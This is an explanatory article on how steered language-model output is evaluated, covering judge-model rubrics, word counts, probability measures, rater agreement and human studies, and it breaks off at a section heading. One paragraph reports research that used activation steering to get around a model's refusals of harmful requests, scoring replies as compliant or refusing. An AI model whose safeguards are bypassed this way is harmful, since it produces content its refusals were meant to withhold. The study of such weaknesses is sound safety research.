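# Measuring steered text: concept fidelity, style accuracy and overlap with training text

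## What steering does and what has to be measured

Steering means changing a language model's output towards a chosen concept or style, such as making it write about bridges or write more politely. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and people can steer it by changing the prompt, the numbers the model computes internally, the choice of the next token, or the weights, which are the parameters set by training. Researchers who compare these interventions need to measure the results numerically. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) remark in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the internal workings of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, that it is difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text.

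The same study led to the best-known case of steering. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic offered users a version of Claude that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into most of its replies. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that he asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels and the model told him to pour the chocolate "over the bridge/brick combination".

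Suppose a user asks for a tomato soup recipe while someone steers the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a good test because cooking has nothing to do with bridges, so any mention of a bridge in the answer almost certainly comes from the steering.

### The main ways to steer

Prompting is the simplest steering method. The operator puts an instruction before the user's question, such as a request to mention the bridge in every answer. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a second language model write this instruction for each concept. A prompt needs no training, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that the operator can't adjust its strength by an exact amount, such as a third.

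Guided decoding steers the model while it generates text, without changing its weights. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, describe two versions, PPLM and GeDi. PPLM uses a classifier that recognises the wanted attribute and shifts the model's internal state in the direction that raises the classifier's score. GeDi compares the probability of every possible next token under a code for the wanted attribute and a code for its opposite. In the soup example, words like "fog" and "suspension" would become more probable at each step.

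Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on texts that show the wanted behaviour, such as a few dozen answers that mention the bridge. Each concept requires a new round of training.

The remaining method adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists its attractions: it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged, costs little to run and combines with prompting. At each layer the model represents each token as a list of numbers, h, which is 1,600 numbers long in the older model GPT-2-XL. To build the vector, a researcher collects positive examples (texts that mention the bridge) and negative examples (texts that do not), runs the model on both, records h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

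v = (mean of h over the positive examples) − (mean of h over the negative examples)

While the model writes its soup recipe, the researcher then replaces h at that layer with

h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Suppose h had only two entries. If the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. With α = 4, steering changes an activation of (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2), and every later layer computes from the changed value.

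Wu and colleagues scale v to length one and set α to a "steering factor" times the largest activation recorded for the concept. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who popularised the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, call their multiplier the injection coefficient and do not rescale the vector in this way. A strength of 4 in one paper is therefore not comparable to a strength of 4 in another.

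The examples used to compute the steering vector matter as much as the steering strength. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair, such as a sentence about constantly talking about weddings and its negation. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Averaging removes what varies between examples and keeps whatever the positive examples share and the negative ones lack, including unintended differences. In *AXBENCH*, GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples and the model under test writes the negative ones, so a vector for the bridge may also carry some of the difference between how the two models write.

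Golden Gate Claude's direction came from a separate network rather than a difference of means. Templeton and colleagues trained this network to find directions in Claude's activations that correspond to recognisable things. They found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and held the activation along it at a fixed high value. In their experiment, the model began to describe itself as the bridge when this value was ten times its usual maximum.

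### Four outputs for one recipe

Suppose one of the steering examples contains this sentence: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and carries six lanes of traffic between San Francisco and Marin County." Here are four invented replies to the request for tomato soup.

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Good reply | Soften an onion in butter, add two tins of tomatoes and simmer for twenty minutes. Blend, then stir in cream until the soup turns the orange of the Golden Gate Bridge. Serve it on a foggy day. |
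| Plain recipe | Soften an onion in butter, add two tins of tomatoes and simmer for twenty minutes. Blend, stir in cream and serve with bread. |
| Gibberish | Bridge the bridge bridge, Golden bridge of bridge and the bridge Gate bridge bridge, bridge in the bridge. |
| Recitation | Soften an onion in butter, add two tins of tomatoes and simmer until the soup is the colour of a famous landmark. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and carries six lanes of traffic between San Francisco and Marin County. Blend, and pour it out like fog. |

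The next table gives each reply plausible scores from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, addressing the request, and being well formed. The last two columns are counts.

| Output | Concept score | Instruction score | Fluency score | Uses of "bridge" | Longest run of words shared with the steering sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
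| Gibberish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Recitation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 19 |

Only the concept score separates the plain recipe from the good reply. The gibberish fails on instruction and fluency but still gets some credit for the concept because the bridge appears in it. The recitation gets full marks on all three ratings, and only the word-by-word comparison with the steering sentence shows that it is copied.

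Steered models do produce replies like the plain recipe and the gibberish. Wu and colleagues asked a steered model to explain natural selection while pushing it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". One reply compared evolution to children in a playground and scored 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. Another, from a different method, began "A new and i. there so not of the" and scored 1 for the concept and 0 for both instruction and fluency. Style measures can also give useless replies a high score. De Langis and colleagues imagine a model trained to be positive that answers every prompt with "This is great, I love it!" A sentiment classifier would pass every reply.

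Wu and colleagues tried to measure all this by asking a single question of a judge model, a language model prompted to rate outputs in place of a person. The judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction, so it would have passed the plain recipe. They then split the question into three, and included the fluency score because a model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person.

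Splitting the question does not help detect the recitation. None of the three judge prompts in *AXBENCH* includes the steering examples, so the judge cannot recognise a sentence copied from them. Yang and colleagues later scored 23 methods in a much broader benchmark with 15 metrics, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, but none of these metrics compares an output with the texts used for steering.

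A vector averaged over a hundred texts seems unlikely to make the model recite any one of them. Quoting the examples in a prompt, or fine-tuning on them, is a far more direct way to cause recitation. But a vector can encode a sentence if someone searches for the right vector. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work by Subramani and others, who searched for a separate vector for each sentence and got the model to reproduce the sentences almost word for word.

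### Concept and style

Here, a concept is what a text is about, and a style is how it is written. The bridge is a concept, and formality is a style. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates formality with two ways of suggesting a meeting on Sunday afternoon: "let's hang out" to a friend, and "We will arrange a meeting" in a professional email. The same soup recipe can be written in a formal or a chatty style.

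The line between style and meaning is blurred, partly because of how researchers define style. Hu and colleagues explain that linguists start from the manner of expression, whereas people who build style-transfer systems treat whatever label their dataset carries as a style. The usual example is sentiment. Turning a negative review into a positive one counts as style transfer, even though it changes the review's meaning. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, use "style transfer" and "attribute transfer" for the same task, but note that "attribute" is the broader word because it also covers changes of meaning, such as sentiment. *AXBENCH* classifies positive sentiment as a concept.

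Style and content are correlated in real text, even when they are carefully defined. Hu and colleagues observe that reviews mentioning pizza tend to be positive because most people like pizza. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) finds that rewriting casual text as formal also softens its sentiment, consistently and in every domain it covers. Researchers disagree about whether style and content can be fully separated. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work on neural rewriting systems in which the two did not separate, along with applied studies that still measure style shift as a separate quantity and get usable numbers.

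Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Style or Content?* that when texts with different style labels also differ in topic, a classifier can guess the label from the topic. If someone steers a model towards the style of a San Francisco guidebook and scores the output with such a classifier, a high score may only reflect mentions of local topics such as bridges.

### Where the measures came from

Most of these measures are older than activation steering. In text style transfer, a system must rewrite a sentence in another style while preserving its content. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) measured success as the share of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the target style. It noted that a model could score 100% by producing only target-style words, so it also measured similarity to the source sentence. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) argued that any comparison of systems must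 measure style strength, content preservation and naturalness.

To measure content, researchers borrowed BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. It fits badly because, as Pauli and colleagues argue, BLEU against the source sentence cannot distinguish a change of style from a mistake in content, so the score drops as the rewrite changes more of the style. Sharing words with the source counts in a style transfer system's favor, but when a steered model shares long runs of words with its steering examples, it may be copying them.

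In controllable text generation, the field that produced guided decoding, a model writes new text from a prompt and has no source sentence to preserve. Evaluations rely on classifiers to detect the attribute and on perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable under a language model, to measure fluency. Turner and colleagues applied these methods to activation steering. To test a vector for weddings, they counted completions containing words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", and found them in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. They scored sentiment with a classifier, fluency with perplexity, and relevance by the similarity between the prompt and its continuation. They also had GPT-3.5 rate whether texts were on topic, an early use of a judge model for steering.

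Other early checks produced no numbers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's first steering experiments, including the one with the bridge, as qualitative. The three ratings in *AXBENCH* correspond closely to the three requirements from style transfer. The concept score corresponds to style strength, and the fluency score to naturalness. There is no source text to compare against, so the instruction score stands in for content preservation. It is a much looser test, because the judge is told to check only whether the reply is on the topic of the request.

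### Validity and reliability

A measure is valid if it tracks the property it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Counting the word "bridge" is reliable, because any program will find ten in the gibberish every time, but it is not a valid measure of good steering, because it ranks the gibberish first.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take the two ideas from educational testing and give them a form that suits text generation. An observed score X is the true score T plus an error E. If E is random, it averages out over repeated measurements. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the systems under test:

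reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Nobody can observe T, but we can estimate reliability by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores. For a word count, the correlation is exactly 1. For a judge model it may be lower, because the model's replies can vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues left their judge at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps some randomness in its replies. Averaging several ratings of each soup recipe would reduce the effect of this variation.

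Averaging does not remove systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction every time and so reduces validity. If a judge consistently and wrongly gives the recitation a 2 for the concept, the mean of a hundred ratings is still 2.

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) describes a common trade-off between human ratings and automatic metrics. Human ratings are more valid because they are closer to what people experience, but they are subjective and less reliable. Automatic metrics are consistent but only approximate that experience. Judge models do not fit this scheme well because, although they are automatic, their scores can be inconsistent, as human ratings can, and also consistently wrong, as a word count can.

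Researchers usually test an automatic score by its correlation with human ratings. As Xiao and colleagues explain, the correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a judge model has a reliability of 0.8 and the human raters only 0.5, the maximum correlation is √0.4, or about 0.63. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with those raters is close to that maximum, which is limited mainly by the human ratings.

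## Rating concept fidelity with a judge model

Several steering studies from 2026 rate their outputs with the judge prompts from *AXBENCH*, or with reworded versions of them. Small decisions in those prompts therefore affect many published numbers.

### The AXBENCH procedure

The concepts in *AXBENCH* are phrases that a language model wrote, each describing one direction inside another model. They come from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Anthropic used to find its bridge direction, splits a model's activations into thousands of these directions, called features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 phrases for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Some are concrete, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition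 of entities", would fit almost any text.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 72 positive steering examples by working the concept into answers to ordinary questions. It is prompted to avoid the words in the concept's label where possible. The model under test answers another 72 questions normally, and these same answers are the negative examples for every concept.

The researchers then steer the model and collect new text. They draw ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, and generate up to 128 tokens (about a hundred words) for each instruction at each of 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rates each of the resulting 140 outputs per concept three times. For 500 concepts, that is 210,000 judge calls for a single method at a single layer, so the judge has to be cheap. The researchers use five of the ten instructions to pick the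 strength and report the score from the other five. An average of five ratings from 0 to 2 can only move in steps of 0.2, so the result for any one concept is coarse, and the benchmark relies on averaging over hundreds of concepts.

### Three separate judge calls

Each call gives the judge only the material for one rating.

| Rating | What the judge sees | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Concept label and output | Concept absent | Present, but minimally or awkwardly | Fuller and more natural integration |
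| Instruction | User's instruction and output | Unrelated | Related only minimally or indirectly | Clearly and directly related in topic |
| Fluency | Output only | Incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Fluent and almost perfect |

This separation addresses the failure of the single combined question. The concept call leaves out the instruction, so a good answer to the user can't make up for failing to mention the bridge. But if the user had asked about San Francisco, the concept rating would not account for the bridge already being part of the topic. All three prompts require a short explanation before the rating, which Wu and colleagues say worked much better in their own trials than asking for the score directly.

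The scores given earlier to the first three soup replies follow from these definitions. For example, the gibberish gets 1 for the concept because it includes the bridge, but awkwardly. The recitation is harder to score. It gets 2 for the instruction because it is about soup. But a strict judge could deduct a fluency point for the jump from tomatoes to traffic lanes, since the fluency prompt mentions awkward transitions. The judge could also deduct a concept point for the same jump, because level 2 requires natural integration. Both deductions would be for clumsiness, so a copied sentence that fitted smoothly into the recipe would keep full marks.

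Level 1 includes very different replies. In Wu and colleagues' natural selection examples, two replies steered towards positive sentiment earned 1. One calls evolution fascinating and compares it to a sculptor at work, while the other describes a joyful meadow with sunset colours and birdsong. A third reply, about picnics and laughter, never mentions natural selection, yet the paper lists it with 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. This is probably a copying error, because the example before it has the same three ratings.

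### Finer scales and class labels

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that uses the same three questions but has GPT-4.1-mini rate each from 0 to 4. Its 72 concepts cover personality, sentiment and features of language, at three levels of detail. The broadest level specifies an intention, such as enthusiasm, the middle level specifies a manner of expressing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest specifies a particular word, such as "hooray".

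A five-grade scale can record more degrees of partial success. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B averages 1.40 on the broad sentiment concepts, presumably because its ordinary replies are already fairly upbeat. A difference-of-means vector raises the average to 2.79. For specific words such as "hooray", the same method raises the average only from 0.00 to 0.07. The extra grades add little for these concepts, because a word is either in the text or not, and a text search could check for it.

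Studies of personality traits and emotions often use a scale from 0 to 100. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 20 concepts that range from "evil" and "humorous" to "Golden Gate-centric". Its concept prompt defines 0 as absent and 100 as strongly present, and asks for the number alone. Such a scale suits an automatic search for the best layer and strength, because the search can use small differences in the average score. But the prompt describes no score between the two endpoints, so the difference between a 60 and a 70 is undefined. *AXBENCH* at least describes its middle grade in words.

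Judges also use only part of the scale. When Robertson and colleagues asked for each concept with a prompt instead of a vector, 17 of the 20 averages fell between 90 and 95. Scores are even more crowded at the top on PersonalityBench, a test of personality steering with scores up to 5. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports results for six models and two methods. Every personality score lies between 4.84 and 4.96, and every fluency score is 4.99 or 5.00, so a better method could score only slightly higher.

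Replies can also be sorted into classes instead of graded. To find out whether steering could get around a model's refusals, Jafari and colleagues sorted replies to harmful requests into those that complied and those that refused. The resulting percentage is easier to interpret than an average of 59 out of 100, but a reluctant half-answer has to go into one class or the other. Robertson and colleagues combine the two approaches by letting their judge answer "REFUSAL" in place of a number. This distinguishes a model that declines to write something evil from one that tries and does it weakly.

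Emotions can also show up in what a model does. Jafari and colleagues steered models towards anger, fear and three other emotions, then had them divide money in two economic games. For each of 15 combinations of emotion and role, the change in behaviour scored 2 points if it matched the direction found in people, 1 if it was unclear and 0 if it went the other way. This scoring needs no judge model, but changes in random directions would earn about 15 of the 30 points, and models steered with their method scored between 15 and 22.

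### Counting concept words

Word counts, like the earlier count of wedding words, work best when the concept has a fixed form. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, built a separate vector for each of several hundred temperatures and searched the steered text for the target number. For Fahrenheit temperatures, the success rate was 3% to 20%, depending on the layer. The steering was also weak by their judge model's ratings, with average combined scores between 0.12 and 0.34 out of 2. The search accepted the number without a degree sign, which is reasonable because the test prompts asked for thermometer readings, though in a recipe the same number would more likely be a cooking time.

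Counting whole words causes two kinds of error with looser concepts. It can miss text that expresses the concept in other words. One of Cowley and colleagues' positive examples for "snow" describes snowflakes settling outside a bakery and "a soft flurry of white" at the door, but it never uses "snow" as a separate word, so the count would be zero. It can also include words used in a different sense, so a reply about a dental bridge would count towards the Golden Gate Bridge. To test for this second error, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write texts that use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

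They also trained a word counter for each concept, which learned from the steering examples how much weight to give each word. They compared it with the judge on labelled texts using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The judge averaged 0.929 and the word counter 0.914. The word counter did better on one of the four sets of concepts, with 0.931 against the judge's 0.921.

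So vocabulary alone is enough to recognise most of these concepts, at least in this kind of text. The comparison favours the counter, though, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts for both training and testing, and Wu and colleagues note that the counter relies on statistical patterns in machine-written text. Steered output can be far less regular, as the gibberish about bridges shows.

### Probabilities of target answers

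Another measure uses the model's probabilities and doesn't require a full reply. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, such as which of two landmarks the model prefers, and records, before and after steering, the probability of the answer that matches the concept.

The arithmetic shows why this measure responds so directly to a steering vector. At the end of its computation, the model has a final list of numbers h, and every token in its vocabulary has a fixed output vector e. The model scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written h·e, and then converts the scores to probabilities. As Jafari and colleagues show, the part of the conversion that depends on all the other tokens cancels when we compare two answers A and B:

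log(P(A) / P(B)) = h · (e_A − e_B)

If steering adds αv to this final h, the log ratio changes by α times v · (e_A − e_B). Suppose v · (e_A − e_B) is 0.9 and the log ratio is −1.4 before steering. Between these two answers, the model then chooses A with probability 0.20. A strength of 2 raises the log ratio to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. A strength of 10 raises the probability to 0.9995. The relation is only approximate when steering adds the vector at an earlier layer, because later layers alter its effect.

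The measure is precise and needs no judge, but it covers only one choice at one position. At a strength of 10, the model might be unable to write a sentence, yet the probability of A would still look excellent. Robertson and colleagues note that many early steering vectors had a related problem. They came from multiple-choice examples, which limited how well they transferred to open-ended text.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six personas and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherency. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the written replies were already incoherent. MMLU measures knowledge rather than concept fidelity, but the result shows that a model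 can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write coherently.

### Small changes in the rubric

The *AXBENCH* concept prompt instructs the judge to disregard grammar and logical coherence, but a reply must integrate the concept naturally to earn the top grade. A garbled reply can therefore lose points for the same fault under both concept and fluency. Cowley and colleagues rewrote the prompt to count the concept "in any visible form". Under their version, a passing mention or a one-sentence aside earns 1, and a central or recurring feature earns 2.

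Here are plausible concept scores for the soup replies under both wordings.

| Output | AXBENCH wording | Cowley and colleagues' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 2 | 1 |
| Plain recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 1 | 2 |
| Recitation | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

The two wordings rank the good reply and the gibberish in opposite orders. The good reply's one graceful mention of the bridge counts as natural integration under the *AXBENCH* wording, but as a passing mention under Cowley and colleagues' wording, which would count the bridge as a recurring feature of the gibberish. Neither wording is wrong, but they measure different things. Cowley and colleagues' version measures how much of the concept is present and uses the other two ratings to detect nonsense, while the *AXBENCH* version includes some judgement of quality in the concept score. The good reply would probably score even lower under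 Robertson and colleagues' definition of the Golden Gate concept, which calls for a model that "obsessively references" the bridge.

A more mundane problem is that a limit of 128 tokens cuts off many replies mid-sentence. *AXBENCH* calls the text a "sentence fragment" and tells the fluency judge to ignore completeness. In the printed examples, a reply that stops at "It's a beautiful" still received 2 for fluency. The playground reply, which reads well but ends on a bare list number, received 1, though the ending may not be the reason.

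Cowley and colleagues added a note that stopping mid-sentence is not a defect, but their prompt sets fluency to 0 for a text that ends mid-word, which it counts as a real failure of generation. Because the length limit counts tokens, it can also cut a word in half, so a good reply could score 0 by chance.

Ratings of text quality can also depend on the concept itself. Robertson and colleagues instruct the judge to rate coherence independently of other traits. But when they prompted Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic, without a steering vector, its replies averaged only 45.5 out of 100 for coherence, and self-deprecating replies averaged 48.4. The judge probably marked the apathetic replies down because they barely engaged with the question. A low coherence score therefore does not always mean that steering has damaged the text. The judge was more lenient with replies that deliberately made things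 up, which averaged 86.3 even though the prompt reserves 100 for answers with no hallucinations.

### Vague labels and credit for keywords

A judge can't rate a concept well if the label doesn't specify what to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss higher-level ideas. Xu and colleagues object that the labels describe features inside a model, whereas a steering test needs explicit definitions of behaviour. For example, under the label "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", even the plain soup recipe could earn a point for its statement that the soup should simmer.

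Some concept labels describe what a model would do without steering. Jafari and colleagues show a reply to "How to lose weight?" that was steered towards "Elements related to lists and structured requests" and consists of ten short tips. Many unsteered models would also answer that question with a list, so a high concept score would be weak evidence that the steering worked. Scoring unsteered replies to the same questions, as Xu and colleagues do, provides a baseline. They also rewrite test questions whose phrasing might prompt the concept without steering.

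Text can match other concept labels just by using the right vocabulary. In another of Jafari and colleagues' examples, the concept is scientific terms related to research findings, and the user asks what drawers to have for clothes. The steered model replies that "Recent studies indicate a correlation between drawer design and optimal apparel access". GPT-4o-mini gave this reply 2 each for concept, instruction and fluency, and a human rater also gave it 2 for the concept. Both concept ratings fit the label, because the reply is full of scientific terms. The studies it mentions were probably never done, but this doesn't lower its scores because none of the three ratings covers truth.

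A judge model can give credit for keywords even when the text makes no sense, as with the garbled *AXBENCH* reply quoted earlier. Low ratings for instruction and fluency help identify such replies, but not a fluent reply that mentions the bridge once for no reason, which is arguably what users of a steered model would find most annoying.

### Changing the judge

To test how far their results depended on the judge, Robertson and colleagues had three models rate the same 88,000 replies from Gemma 3 27B. The replies covered 20 concepts, each tested with 39 combinations of layer and steering strength, plus prompting. The average concept score was 59.2 from Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

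A gap of 19 points is large enough that, if scores above 50 counted as successful steering, the average reply would pass with one judge and fail with the other two. But the judges mostly agreed on which settings scored higher. The next table gives the correlations between their average scores for each setting. Pearson correlations use the scores themselves, while Spearman correlations use only their order.

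| Pair of judges | Concept, Pearson | Coherence, Pearson | Concept, Spearman | Coherence, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B and Nova 2 Lite | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The low Spearman values for coherence come from settings with scores bunched between 90 and 100, where many tie and the order means little. The high values need some caution too, because each setting's score is an average over at least 100 replies, which cancels much of the random error in single ratings. The settings also range from weak to very strong steering, and judges can easily agree about the extremes.

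Judges agree in practice if they would lead a researcher to choose the same setting. Robertson and colleagues had each judge pick the best layer and strength for each concept, using concept and coherence together. All three judges picked the same setting for 9 of the 20 concepts, two of the three agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. The scores of the chosen settings were still closely correlated across judges, so the judges often seem to have been choosing between settings that were about equally good.

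Jafari and colleagues ran a similar check on *AXBENCH* outputs from Gemma-2-2B, using judges from three companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.81 over all outputs, and for single methods it ranged from 0.83 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, to 0.33 for DPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies and is the objective behind their own method. Alpha was 0.71 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.65 for prompting.

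Six of the seven methods fall below the overall figure. Pooling the outputs mixes methods that usually succeed with methods that usually fail, and judges easily agree on that difference. Within one method, they have to agree on finer distinctions. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO outputs may express the concept more subtly, which would make them harder to rate.

Jafari and colleagues found that one of their judges was consistently more lenient than the others, notably with DPO and prompting. A judge's leniency could change which method scores highest if it favours some methods over others. The ranking of methods was stable across their judges, but the risk is greater when two methods have close scores and a study uses only one judge.

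### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Jafari and colleagues raise this concern about steering research, where the same model family sometimes supplies both the training texts and the ratings. The studies covered here differ in how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training texts.

| Study | Source of the steering examples | Judge |
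|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Positive examples by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Cowley and colleagues | Mostly Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Robertson and colleagues | Replies by the steered model to prompts by GPT-5 | Gemma 3 12B |
| Izawa and colleagues | Replies by the steered model to published prompts and prompts by GPT-5 | GPT-4.1-mini |

The overlap is greatest in *AXBENCH*, where GPT-4o-mini also writes the instructions for the prompting method. A steering method that makes Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini could gain points for familiar phrasing as well as for the concept. Fine-tuning on the positive examples seems especially likely to do this, because it trains Gemma to reproduce them.

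The cross-check by Robertson and colleagues hints at family preference. All 88,000 replies came from a Gemma model, and the Gemma judge gave the highest concept scores, 11.5 points above those from GPT-4.1 mini. But that judge may give higher scores to replies from any family. Testing this would require each judge to rate replies from several families. If the Gemma judge also scored Llama's replies 11.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini did, the gap would reflect general leniency. If the gap for Llama were only 4 points, the other 7.5 would point to a preference for its own family.

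Jafari and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question for *AXBENCH* either. Their judges come from three companies, but the steering methods were trained on positive examples written only by GPT-4o-mini. A fair test would train the same methods on examples from a second model and check whether each judge still rated the same methods highest.

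## Human rating scales and how far raters agree

Two judge models can agree with each other and still rate differently from people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores from two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both judges also gave higher scores than people did, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by almost 10. Larger judges may match people more closely, but checking this requires human ratings.

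People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

### Grades, preferences and lists

Researchers can ask people to grade each output, to choose the one they prefer, or to name its style from a list.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studied steering towards analogies in three families of models, using both grades and preferences. Fifteen people in the United States graded the quality of the analogies in three kinds of reply without knowing which was which. Prompted replies averaged 3.80, steered replies 3.16 and literal replies 1.32. These grades show the size of each gap as well as the order. They can also be compared directly with the grades from a judge model that used the same rubric, and the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.66.

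The human grades correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy grades as with its fluency or instruction-following grades. This is evidence that the raters were responding to the analogies and not just rewarding good prose.

A rating is only as precise as the rater's idea of what each score means, and an average can hide a serious fault. Some earlier work on style control addressed the second problem by asking for ratings from 1 to 5 on several criteria and counting an output as a success only if it got 4 or 5 on every one. A reply with 5 for style, 5 for fluency and 2 for content fails this test, although its average is 4. However, a near miss then counts the same as gibberish.

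Raters in *From Geometry to Behavior* preferred prompted replies 53.7% of the time and steered replies 33.3% of the time, which leaves about 13% for literal replies. Asking for a preference avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters, because a strict rater is equally strict with every option. But the percentages could be the same even if all the replies were bad. People can also prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, many would probably choose the plain soup recipe over the steered one because it doesn't mention the bridge.

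In the list format, the rater reads an output and picks its style from several options. In one earlier study of style-controlled dialogue, raters picked the target style 34% to 42% of the time. How good that result is depends on the length of the list, since guessing would succeed 20% of the time with five styles and 50% with two. The format has a clear advantage over grading because raters must recognise the style from the text alone. A rater who is told that the target is "formal" will look for signs of formality. Wrong answers are useful too. If raters keep choosing "polite" for text that should be formal, the steering may be producing a neighbouring style, or the two labels may be too similar.

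### A study with 23 raters

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) describe a human study step by step in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They propose CCS, a way of computing steering vectors that filters out incidental features of the steering examples, such as topic. They compared CCS with three other steering methods and an unsteered model on concepts from *AXBENCH*.

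The study used ten concepts and six instructions for each, so the five methods produced 300 outputs. The judge model failed to return a score for four of them, leaving 296. Each of the 23 raters scored 17 or 18 outputs in about half an hour, without knowing which method had produced them. No rater saw two outputs for the same instruction.

Every output took the rater through three screens in a fixed order, with no way back:

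1. The reply alone, to rate its fluency.
2. The reply with the user's instruction, to rate how closely it relates to the request.
3. The reply with the concept, to rate how much of the concept is there.

If raters saw the concept first, they might notice that a soup recipe has a bridge forced into it and then mark down the writing as well. The screens prevent this. They also give people the same information as the judge gets in its three separate calls, except that people have already read the instruction when they rate the concept.

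Before starting, each rater scored two gold items, which are test questions with a known answer. One was a reply that repeated the same sentence three times and had to get 0 for fluency. The other was an unsteered answer to a translation request and had to get 0 for a concept about product development. Xenos and colleagues followed a preregistered rule and excluded anyone who failed either item. This removes people who click at random, but both correct answers are at the bottom of the scale, so a rater who could not tell a 1 from a 2 would still pass.

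The researchers also chose concepts that people could reasonably rate. They left out code and mathematics, as well as concepts such as punctuation marks, where successful steering looks the same as damaged text. The study therefore provides no evidence about how well the judge rates these harder concepts.

The raters needed more guidance than the judge's prompts contain. According to Xenos and colleagues, people without it treat lists and headings as bad writing and lower the concept rating when the concept does not belong in the reply. This kind of steering is supposed to force a concept into an unrelated reply, so the researchers told the raters to ignore whether the concept belonged.

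They also described a concept rating of 1 as "a passing mention, a single forced word". Under this wording, as under Cowley and colleagues', the good soup reply could drop from a 2 to a 1, so the difference in instructions could explain some of the disagreement between people and the judge.

### How often the raters agreed

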